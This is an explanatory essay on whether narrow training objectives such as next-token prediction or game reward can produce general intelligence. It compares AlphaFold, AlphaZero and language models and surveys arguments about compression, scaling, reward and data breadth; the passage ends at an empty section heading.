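# Whether narrow training objectives yield general intelligence: evidence from protein folding, game engines and language models

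## Objectives, training data and what "general" means

A training objective is the quantity that developers train a machine-learning system to improve, such as the accuracy of its predictions or the share of games it wins. The objective usually concerns a single kind of output. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaZero, a game engine from the same company, learned chess by playing against itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text.

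AlphaFold predicts protein structures and AlphaZero plays board games, and neither does much else. Language models translate, write software, prove theorems and answer questions about tax law. Researchers disagree about the reason for this difference. Some hold that guessing the next word is so hard that it forces a system to become broadly competent. Others credit the breadth of the text it learns from, and a third group denies that any of these systems has intelligence, as opposed to skill. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because "narrow" and "general" each have several meanings.

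### What can be narrow

An objective is narrow when it scores one kind of output, however broad the data. The training distribution, meaning the range of training examples and how often each appears, is narrow when the examples are much alike. An output format is narrow when the system can give only one kind of answer. An ability is narrow when the system can do only the task it was trained on. A system can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another.

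| System | Objective | Training distribution | Output format | Resulting ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Match between predicted and measured structure | Proteins of known structure, with related sequences | Positions of atoms | Structures of proteins, including ones that no laboratory has measured |
| Self-play chess engine (AlphaZero) | Success in the game | Positions from its own games | A legal move and an estimate of the result | Chess above the level of the best human players |
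| Language model, before later training | Probability given to the next token | Web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code | Text | Thousands of tasks, at uneven levels |

All the objectives in the table are narrow, so a narrow objective cannot by itself explain why AlphaFold remained a specialist. But the language model differs from the other systems in both its data and its output format, and its task may also be harder, so the comparison alone cannot show which difference matters. Finding out requires experiments that change one column and hold the others fixed, such as training a model on next-token prediction using only records of chess games.

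A system's output format limits which abilities it can show in ordinary use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the company's description of one of its language models, lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and only text as output. Text can express a chess move, a computer program, a proof or a command to other software. A chess engine only chooses among legal moves, so it cannot answer a question about French history. If training had given the engine some competence outside chess, ordinary use would not reveal it. Researchers would have to examine the inside of the network, or attach a new output to it and train that part on another task.

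### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. They start out random, and so the first outputs are useless. Training then repeats a short cycle. The network receives an example and computes an output; a formula scores the error; calculus gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to reduce that error; and the training program shifts every weight slightly in that direction. Over many cycles the errors shrink. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that make the following quantity small:

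L(θ) = average of ℓ(θ, x) over examples x from D

Here ℓ is the penalty on a single example, which expresses the objective, and D is the training distribution. A developer can keep ℓ and replace D, so the label "next-token predictor" describes a system poorly until one knows which tokens it learned from.

A self-play engine needs no existing examples because it generates its own by playing against itself. The result of each game supplies the score, and D shifts as the engine improves. This is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training makes those that earned a reward more likely.

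Language models are trained in several stages. Many developers publish little about theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the larger model, which has 32 billion weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learned to predict about 5.5 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and similar material. The team then trained it on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, a step it calls midtraining, and after that on long documents. The midtraining data included instructions and written-out chains of reasoning, added to prepare the model for later training. So the model had learned from more than naturally occurring text even before the later stages began.

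Post-training came last. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated selected answers, many with long reasoning. In preference tuning, it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and earned rewards for good ones. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9, though a short stage can still change the model a great deal.

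Many of the rewards in that last step are verifiable, meaning they are determined by an automatic check of the answer. A program compares a number with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The result of a chess game is also a verifiable reward, so in this respect the training of language models has become more like that of game engines. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents another language model, explains that such checks are appealing because the usual alternative is a second network trained to imitate human judgement, and noise in its output can obscure the training signal.

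In a typical run, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training then makes the successful attempts more probable. If every attempt fails, they all earn zero and training has nothing to reinforce. Verma (2026) calls this the cold-start problem in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training. The earlier stages of training therefore have to produce a model that already succeeds sometimes. Checking only the final answer also leaves the model's reasoning untested. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes models that reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. They exploit shortcuts, which are patterns that give right answers in training without capturing what makes them right.

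Today's leading language models are trained with more than next-token prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data for post-training, including theorem-proving material. The success of such models in mathematics and programming is therefore weak evidence about what prediction alone can do. Models without post-training provide better evidence.

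Researchers disagree about how much each stage of training contributes. Verma, whose experiments ran on one or a few processors, holds that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities without adding new ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* gives it a larger role, arguing that midtraining puts the basic skills in place and reinforcement learning then explores problems harder than the familiar ones. Ettinger and colleagues found gains at each stage of post-training. They also note that the question has been hard to settle partly because the leading open experiments start from models whose developers have not disclosed the earlier training data. If that data contained the test questions, a meaningless reward can raise the score as much as a correct one, and the experimenter will credit the reward with knowledge the model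 already had.

### Transfer and unfamiliar inputs

Whether ability extends beyond the training task is a question about transfer, which is how training on one task affects performance at another. Near transfer occurs between similar tasks. A network that can recognise cars in photographs may need fewer examples to learn to recognise trucks, since wheels and windows look much the same on both. Far transfer occurs between tasks that have little in common, as would happen if practice at chess made a system better at arithmetic word problems. To measure either, researchers compare a system that had the earlier training with an otherwise equal one that did not. The difference can be negative, because earlier training sometimes makes a system worse at the new task.

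The distance between two tasks is a matter of degree, and it is easy to misjudge with language models. Two tasks that seem unrelated to a person may both appear in the pretraining text with full solutions. Apparent far transfer may then result from training on both tasks.

Out-of-distribution testing keeps the task the same but uses inputs unlike any in training. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) calls success on new photographs of the same sort "local generalization", which machine learning has pursued since the 1950s. Pencil drawings of cats and dogs would be an out-of-distribution test. A network that had relied on a shortcut such as the texture of fur would do well on the photographs and fail on the drawings.

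Chollet also distinguishes inputs that are new only to the system from inputs that are also new to its developers. Developers who know the test can build the answer into the program, and its success then reflects their ability rather than the system's. For language models, it is hard even to say what lies outside the training distribution, because it covers much of the public internet. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends private test questions and an independent audit of both the questions and the results.

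### Three meanings of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to psychometrics, the science of mental testing, which has its own definition of the term. Three meanings recur in the argument over narrow training.

The oldest and most abstract of them is success over many environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed existing definitions and drew from them the idea of an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to a system's actions with observations and rewards, be it a maze, a card game or a stock market. Their measure for a system π is

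Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter apply the measure to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its V for chess is very high, but its total is very low because chess is one term with a small weight and Deep Blue scores little anywhere else. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had brought rewards could score higher, because it would gain a little in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would remain a formidable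 player while Deep Blue would be useless without human help. This does not show how a self-play engine such as AlphaZero would do, because AlphaZero learned chess, whereas engineers programmed Deep Blue to play it. No algorithm can compute K, so in practice the score can only be approximated.

A more familiar meaning of "general" is breadth across the tasks that human minds can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten domains, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics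 and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, but GPT-5's scores illustrate jagged capabilities, a profile in which a system excels at hard tasks and fails at tasks that people find easy.

Burnell and colleagues also use ten headings, which they call faculties, but they do not add up the results. For each faculty, from perception to social cognition, they would compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system below the middle of that sample on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, however well it did on the rest. They judge only performance, regardless of how the system achieves it. They would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so a language model that called a chess engine would get credit for the engine's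 moves. This is reasonable for someone buying the system, but it makes it harder to tell what a single objective produced.

Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he defines this efficiency formally. He doesn't measure skill itself because developers can produce as much of it as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, for example, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could have applied to something else. The same inference fails for a machine that reached that level through training data or built-in knowledge, so on this view no single task, however difficult, can demonstrate intelligence.

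A self-play chess engine does badly by all of these standards. How well language models do depends on the standard, and sometimes on how one applies it. GPT-5's 57 points are a sign of rapid progress if scores for separate abilities can be added together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines how claims about AGI fare under competing definitions, instead treats the same kind of psychometric test as requiring parity across the full profile of abilities. The 2025 systems do not pass under that reading.

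Under the efficiency standard, a language model's rating depends heavily on what counts as experience. If pretraining counts, the model appears inefficient because it needed trillions of tokens to acquire its skills. After pretraining, however, the same model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and if only those examples count, the model learns quickly. Whether it is fair to leave out pretraining depends on whether the task was new to the model or had already appeared in the pretraining text.

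## The case that a hard enough narrow objective is sufficient

An objective can be easy to state and very hard to meet. Developers train language models to predict the next token, but the training texts include proofs, court judgments and quarrels between friends, and a knowledge of mathematics, law and people helps to predict how these continue. Some researchers conclude that the simplicity of an objective does not limit what a system has to learn to meet it. The best-developed versions of this view concern prediction, as in language models, and reward, as in game engines.

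### Prediction as compression

The penalty in next-token prediction is the cross-entropy loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on the token that does come next is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token given probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one given 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one given 1/1,024 costs 10. The costs add up along a text of T tokens:

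loss(x₁ … x_T) = − Σ log₂ q(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1})

Here q is the model's probability for each token, given the tokens before it. A text of two tokens, with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2, costs 3 bits. The expected cost over the whole training distribution p has two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p‖q) is the extra loss caused by the model's errors. It reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, including in passages where the next word depends on a calculation or a hidden motive.

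These are the same bits that measure file size. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. For example, two binary digits can identify one of four equally likely tokens. With a method called arithmetic coding, the code for a whole text comes within about 2 bits of its total loss. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and vice versa. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, relies on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and describes most techniques of modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

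When rules produced the data, compressing it well requires knowledge of those rules. Suppose a file lists all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. A program that treats the answers' digits as random needs about 3.3 bits to store each one, while a program that can add needs none because it can compute the answers. The rule for addition takes far less space than the answers.

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, turned this idea into a theory of ideal prediction in the 1960s. His predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and it predicts by a weighted vote. For any process μ that a computer could simulate, the result satisfies

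loss of Solomonoff's predictor ≤ loss of a predictor that already knows μ + K(μ)

up to a small constant, where K(μ) is again roughly the length of the shortest program for μ. If a million-bit program captures the regularities in a text, the ideal predictor wastes at most about a million bits on learning them, whether the text has a million tokens or a trillion. No computer can run this procedure. The same is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's prediction with the pursuit of reward. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, call AIXI well-posed but uncomputable. The theory therefore shows that prediction as an objective has no built-in ceiling short of every computable pattern. It doesn't show how far a real network will get.

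### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known informal version of the argument the day after the company released GPT-4. He was speaking with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a conversation that Thompson (2023) transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that he is about to name the culprit. The next word is a name, and predicting it well requires following the plot. Sutskever claims that a model's understanding of the text increases as it gets better at predicting such words.

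He also argued that ordinary text should contain a great deal to learn because it is "a projection of the world". A network that compresses it well, on this view, has to represent the process that produced it, including people's hopes and motives. As early evidence he cited an OpenAI experiment in which a small network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. His other example was that networks trained only on text can rank red as closer to orange than to blue, because facts about the visible world gradually enter what people write.

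Sutskever argued in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a system trained to predict human writing could become more capable than the writers. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example that helps explain why. A doctor only has to record that a patient with a cough then developed a fever, but a model that predicts the word "fever" from the earlier notes has to anticipate the course of the disease, which is much harder. Because the text depends partly on events in the world, the writers' abilities do not limit what a predictor could usefully learn.

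Understanding would help a model predict the word in the detective argument, but the argument doesn't show that any particular model predicts it by understanding. Sutskever was cautious on this point, and said in the same conversation that GPT-4's reasoning was not yet at the level of some of its other capabilities.

### The scaling hypothesis

A demanding enough objective is sufficient only if training can meet it. According to the scaling hypothesis, it can. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3, states its strong form, which is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

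Branwen calls networks "lazy" because they learn memorised fragments and superficial patterns first, and a small network with little data will stop there. But memorising becomes inefficient when the data are too varied. A network could store tens of thousands of additions in the space a general method for adding would take, but not every sum that occurs, openly or implicitly, in a large part of the internet. At some point the most efficient way to predict the sums is to do the arithmetic. Branwen suggests that in-context learning arose in a similar way, from so many slightly different tasks that a general method of learning was more efficient than a separate solution for each.

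The essay traces this progression through rough figures for the loss per character of English text.

| What the model has picked up | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all 256 values of a byte equally likely | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | About 5 |
| Words, punctuation and plurals | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | Under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | About 2 |
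| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| Performance of people at the same guessing task | About 0.7 |

Under the hypothesis, generality depends on varied data as well as the objective. Branwen's statement of it refers to simple learning methods applied to "diverse experiences", and the argument about addition also relies on the variety of the data. That argument supports the claim that a single way of scoring outputs does not prevent generality, but it does not show that the same objective would have similar effects on narrower data.

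Branwen also doubted the argument that perfect prediction requires intelligence. It had long seemed to him too much like a magic trick, comparable to AIXI and other schemes that solve AI in theory but need impossible amounts of computation. He thought real training might need more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to abstract. GPT-3's performance changed his mind, and he knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, when such abilities would appear.

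### The training task and the trained system

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that people who make the common objection that a language model is still only a next-token predictor are confusing the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a mathematics problem is thinking about mathematics and need not think about reproduction at any step.

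Alexander concedes that this comparison is slightly off. Evolution corresponds more closely to the companies that design AI systems, while next-token prediction corresponds to how brains learn during life. According to predictive coding, an influential theory, brains learn partly by predicting what they will sense next. A child learns to add partly because adding helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who adds is not aware of predicting anything.

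He takes his machine example from work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network represents the running count of characters as a helix-like curve in six dimensions and compares this count with other quantities by rotating the curve. Nobody would have guessed this method from the objective of predicting the next token.

Because an objective is distinct from the mechanism that meets it, a simple objective need not produce a simple mechanism. The distinction is weaker support for the claim that the mechanism will be general. Selection for reproduction produced humans, but it also produced barnacles and bacteria, which have been reproducing for far longer. These organisms have different bodies and live in different environments, so we can't tell how much intelligence a process will produce just from what it selects for.

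### Where the loss goes

The prediction argument is weakest where it moves from a perfect predictor to a finite one. A perfect predictor of a detective novel would need to solve the murder, but a finite model only has to lower its average loss, which it can do in many other ways.

Invented but realistic numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a detective novel is 100,000 tokens long and a model's loss on it is 2 bits per token, or 200,000 bits. If eight suspects are equally likely when the last page names the culprit, the name adds 3 bits to the loss. Solving the murder would remove those 3 bits, which are 0.0015% of the total. A crude rule, such as that the culprit is always one of the two least suspicious characters, would remove 2 of the 3 bits without using the clues. Predicting the author's punctuation slightly better, by 0.0001 bits per token, would remove 10 bits over the whole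 book. The usual training loss also ignores the size of the network, so memorised facts carry no penalty until they take up space needed for something more useful.

*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends this point into a general objection that training by prediction does produce abstractions, but indiscriminately. A model trained on the records of all chess games would learn to play well, but also to play badly in the style of every weak player in the records, and it would learn which openings were fashionable in the 1960s. By the essay's estimate, the records take up several gigabytes, while the chess engine Stockfish, including its rules for judging positions, takes up 3 to 4 megabytes. On that estimate, the information needed to win is less than a thousandth of what the model has to absorb. In most other data the share of useful patterns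 would be smaller still, so for a fixed amount of computing power the loss could keep falling while useful abilities level off.

The comparison with Stockfish exaggerates the problem, because the engine gets much of its strength from searching huge numbers of positions during the game, which its file size doesn't reflect. A network can also learn a weak player's habits and still learn strong play if it has room for both. The objection is about efficiency. Its author agreed in reply to a commenter that enough data and computing power could overcome the problem, but doubted that enough would be available. The essay makes the testable prediction that newer models trained by prediction will barely improve on unfamiliar games at least as complex as chess, even as their scores on traditional tests rise. A clean test would need models without post-training.

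Defenders answer that the order of learning matters more than the number of bits. A model learns easy patterns first because they reduce its loss the most. Once it has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, further improvement has to come from harder patterns. Branwen illustrates this with the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would lose 1 bit at the pronoun. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the mistake. Forgetting over several paragraphs that someone in a story has died adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. In Branwen's phrase, "the last bits are deepest". He compares them to the few important decisions in a person's life, which are a tiny share of all decisions but account for much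 of how that life turns out.

This answer explains why a small share of the loss can matter a great deal, but it also makes the objection harder to dismiss, because the important share might be too small to reach. *larger language models may disappoint you* describes a scenario in which most of the abilities people associate with AGI depend on the last tiny fraction of loss above the entropy of text. That fraction could be too small for any feasible increase in scale to reach, and measuring progress on it would take vastly larger test sets than researchers use. Hongler and colleagues regard pretraining as the best example of a simple training game that leads to general capabilities, but they point out that a developer can play it only once on a given dataset, and with diminishing returns.

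How much ability comes with each reduction in loss therefore has to be measured. In November 2026, Pachocki released figures for OpenAI's models in log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that the test data were the company's internal source code. Small reductions in loss went with large gains in ability, as the defenders would expect, and at least some of the important bits have been within reach.

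The figures cannot show that better prediction caused those gains, because OpenAI changed other things between models, including the amount of reinforcement learning. Pachocki also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not reduce perplexity. Writing out the steps often helps a model solve a problem, so perplexity does not measure all of its ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures of progress, which seems about right.

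Sutskever has since shifted his emphasis. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. These remarks are compatible with the detective argument, which is about what prediction rewards, but harder to reconcile with the expectation that larger models trained in the same way will close the remaining gap.

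### One reward in a rich environment

The argument about reward is similar, with the environment in place of the text. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. Its example from nature is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The single goal therefore requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence.

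Silver and colleagues argue that many different rewards, including trivial ones, would lead to similar abilities if the environment were complex enough. This is a stronger claim than that a designer could produce a given behaviour by rewarding it directly. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might have to find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. They also conjecture that agents which learn by trial and error would acquire such abilities in practice, but they give no guarantee of how much experience this would take.

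Silver and colleagues do not think prediction alone is enough. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience, but it provides no principle for choosing actions. A fixed dataset also mostly contains solutions that someone has already found. Records of squirrels gathering nuts would not show how to build a nut harvester, whereas an agent that acts can try something new and see whether it works. This version of the sufficiency view therefore contradicts the strongest claims for next-token prediction, though pretraining followed by reinforcement learning draws on both views.

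The most detailed reply concerns Silver and colleagues' treatment of reward as a scalar, a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligent agents have conflicting goals, and that a single number cannot always represent the right balance between them. Suppose a delivery robot can follow a reckless policy that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a timid policy that scores 0 and 10, or a balanced policy that scores 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted average of speed and safety, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, so no weights select the balanced one. Another formula, for example the lower of the two scores, would select it. The problem is therefore more with weighted averages than with single numbers, although Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can express some preferences, such as a strict order of priority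 among goals.

They also argue that an agent which has only observed one reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes substantially. An agent that tracks food, safety and speed separately can learn about all of them at once and change its behaviour almost immediately when their importance changes. Adapting to new goals in this way is a large part of what people mean by generality.

Evolution seems to weaken the evidence that Vamplew and colleagues draw from animals. Hunger, thirst, pain and social attachment work on different timescales and through different systems, and they find no plausible chemical or region in the brain that combines these drives into one universal reward. But they also describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness, and evolution produced all of these drives. They accept that an artificial agent with one external reward might likewise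 develop several internal ones, and they agree that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and the beginnings of language. Their remaining objections are largely practical. They argue that designers would do better to build in several objectives than to wait for them to emerge, and that an agent that pursues a single goal without restraint is dangerous. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. The danger is a reason not to build such an agent, but it does not count against the claim that one simple objective could produce broad ability.

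Other critics reject the framework itself. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces it to the economists' picture of people as maximisers of gain and to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with behaviourism, and replied that their agents, unlike those of behaviourism, can build up and use an internal state. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. He argues that Silver and colleagues' paper repeatedly asserts that reward is enough without offering specific evidence.

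The charge of vagueness is hardest to answer where the hypothesis refers to a rich environment. Board games do not count as rich. Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment, and they credit AlphaZero with a variety of abilities specialised to the games it played. Chess has a small board and fixed rules, and winning takes no persuasion, so a chess engine can win without learning anything about the world outside the game. On this account, AlphaZero remained a specialist because its environment required nothing else, and its narrowness is no evidence against the hypothesis. But the paper gives no measure of richness, so a defender could excuse almost any other failure by calling the environment too simple. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to specify, before training began, which abilities an environment requires and how much experience an agent should need to acquire them.

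## The case that generality comes from the breadth of the data

Silver and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's narrowness to its limited environment. A rival account attributes the generality of language models to the breadth of their data. On this view, the models are general because people have left a written record of almost every task they perform. Next-token prediction is a convenient way to learn from that record, and another objective that worked equally well would give much the same result. A model trained by next-token prediction only on records of chess games would learn only to play chess.

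### Many tasks in one loss

Radford, Wu and colleagues gave the classic statement of this idea in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. They suspected that systems at the time generalised badly because developers trained each one on a single task, with data from a single domain. Training one system on many tasks was the obvious remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts had combined only 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and objective. Radford and colleagues thought hundreds or thousands might be necessary, which was too many to build by hand.

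A system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence could call for a translation, a summary or a reply. In ordinary text, the words indicate the task, so a next-token predictor can learn many tasks without labels. The table shows three snippets. Its probabilities are invented, and each answer is treated as a single token.

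| Text so far | Next token | What helps to predict it | Model's probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate the word 'perfume,'" Burr says. "It's somewhat better in French: | parfum | French vocabulary | 1/8 | 3 |
| 345 + 678 = | 1023 | Addition | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| "You forgot my birthday," said Anna. Tom looked at the floor. "I'm so | sorry | How people respond to a reproach | 1/4 | 2 |

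The translation comes from GPT-2's own training data, and the sum from *Why are Large Language Models general learners?*, an introductory essay. The total loss is 15 bits. A model can reduce it by learning French, arithmetic or manners, and training rewards all of these in the same units. Over a whole dataset,

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

where L₁ is the average loss on tokens that belong to the first task, w₁ is the share of such tokens in the data, and so on. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" in *Some intuitions about large language models*, and in his lecture slides Wei writes overall accuracy as a weighted sum of this kind. The objective determines how to score a token, but the data determine the weights. In a file of chess games, every weight except the one for chess is zero.

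Radford and colleagues add that a perfect text predictor would also be perfect at each task, because the loss for a single task is the same loss computed on only some of the tokens. Their early experiments confirmed that large models could learn several tasks by predicting text, though much more slowly than with labelled examples.

To get varied demonstrations of tasks, GPT-2's developers collected the pages behind 45 million links that Reddit users had shared and others had rated well. They trained GPT-2 only on the roughly 8 million documents that remained after cleaning, then had it answer questions about passages from a reading-comprehension test. It scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of the four comparison systems. Those systems had learned from more than 127,000 of the test's own training examples, while GPT-2 had used none and relied on demonstrations scattered through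 ordinary text. But the experiment did not vary the training objective, so it can't show that the objective contributes little.

### Same data, different designs

James Betker made a stronger claim in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), a short post he wrote after almost a year of training image and other generative models at OpenAI. He had noticed that models with enough weights, trained on the same data for long enough, converged to the same behaviour. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, produced the same images as autoregressive models, which generate a picture piece by piece. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else".

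Betker's comparison is relevant to the objective, since the two kinds of model train on different ones. But both objectives reward a model for reproducing the whole range of its training data. A network trained to label the same photographs as cats or dogs could reach a perfect score while ignoring everything that doesn't distinguish the two animals. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience of training models, treats the fact that a model can't ignore parts of the data in this way as the main advantage of next-token prediction. So the objective determines how much of the data a network must learn, but the choice among objectives that require it to learn all of the data may matter little.

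*LLMs on the Line* (2025) supports Betker on the design of language models. It examines how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on another, a measure of how well its learning carries over. The pretraining data had the largest effect on this relationship, while the model's size, training settings and even type of network had little or no effect. Design still affects how much computation a model needs to reach a given loss, and the paper did not compare training objectives.

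Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* attributes each of four past breakthroughs to a new source of data: labelled images, the text of the internet, human judgements of good answers, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. This history supports the view less than it seems to, because human judgements and automatic checks came into use through reinforcement learning, so the objective changed along with the data.

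Branwen argued that broad data leads a network to do more than memorise facts, because variety makes memorising inefficient. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* adds that recurring concepts also matter. The same concept may be explained on the web hundreds of times in slightly different words, and learning it once takes less of a network's capacity than learning every version. Older datasets lacked this combination of variety and recurrence. Researchers typically trained a network on a standard set of handwritten digits 100 times, whereas a language model is usually trained on its data fewer than four times.

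### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, appears to rule out general learners, whatever their data. It states that every method of learning to sort inputs into two classes gets 50% of unseen examples right, averaged over all possible problems of this kind.

For example, suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, and a learner has seen the labels of six. The other two can be labelled in four ways. If all four are equally likely, any pair of guesses will get one label right on average, whatever the learner inferred from the first six.

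The theorem implies that learning requires some assumption about which patterns are more likely. It doesn't show that each practical problem needs a specially designed method, though people often cite it for that. The theorem averages over every possible labelling with equal weight, and almost all of them are random noise that nobody would want to predict.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, which comes from Solomonoff's theory. Among all strings of n bits, the share that can be compressed by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Real datasets can be compressed far more than that, so the problems people care about are unusually simple and make up a tiny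 fraction of the possible ones.

"The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in ..." also reports that neural networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could generate, and untrained networks of the same type had a similar preference. In another experiment, networks designed for photographs were given tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged into the shape of images. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones.

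These results support the breadth view by showing that one design can suit many domains. They also count against Betker's "nothing else", because the network's bias toward simplicity is part of the explanation. But a design that can learn many tasks is different from a trained model that can perform them. For example, the same design might learn to predict airline delays or learn French, but a model trained only on airline delays would not learn French.

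### What wide competence requires

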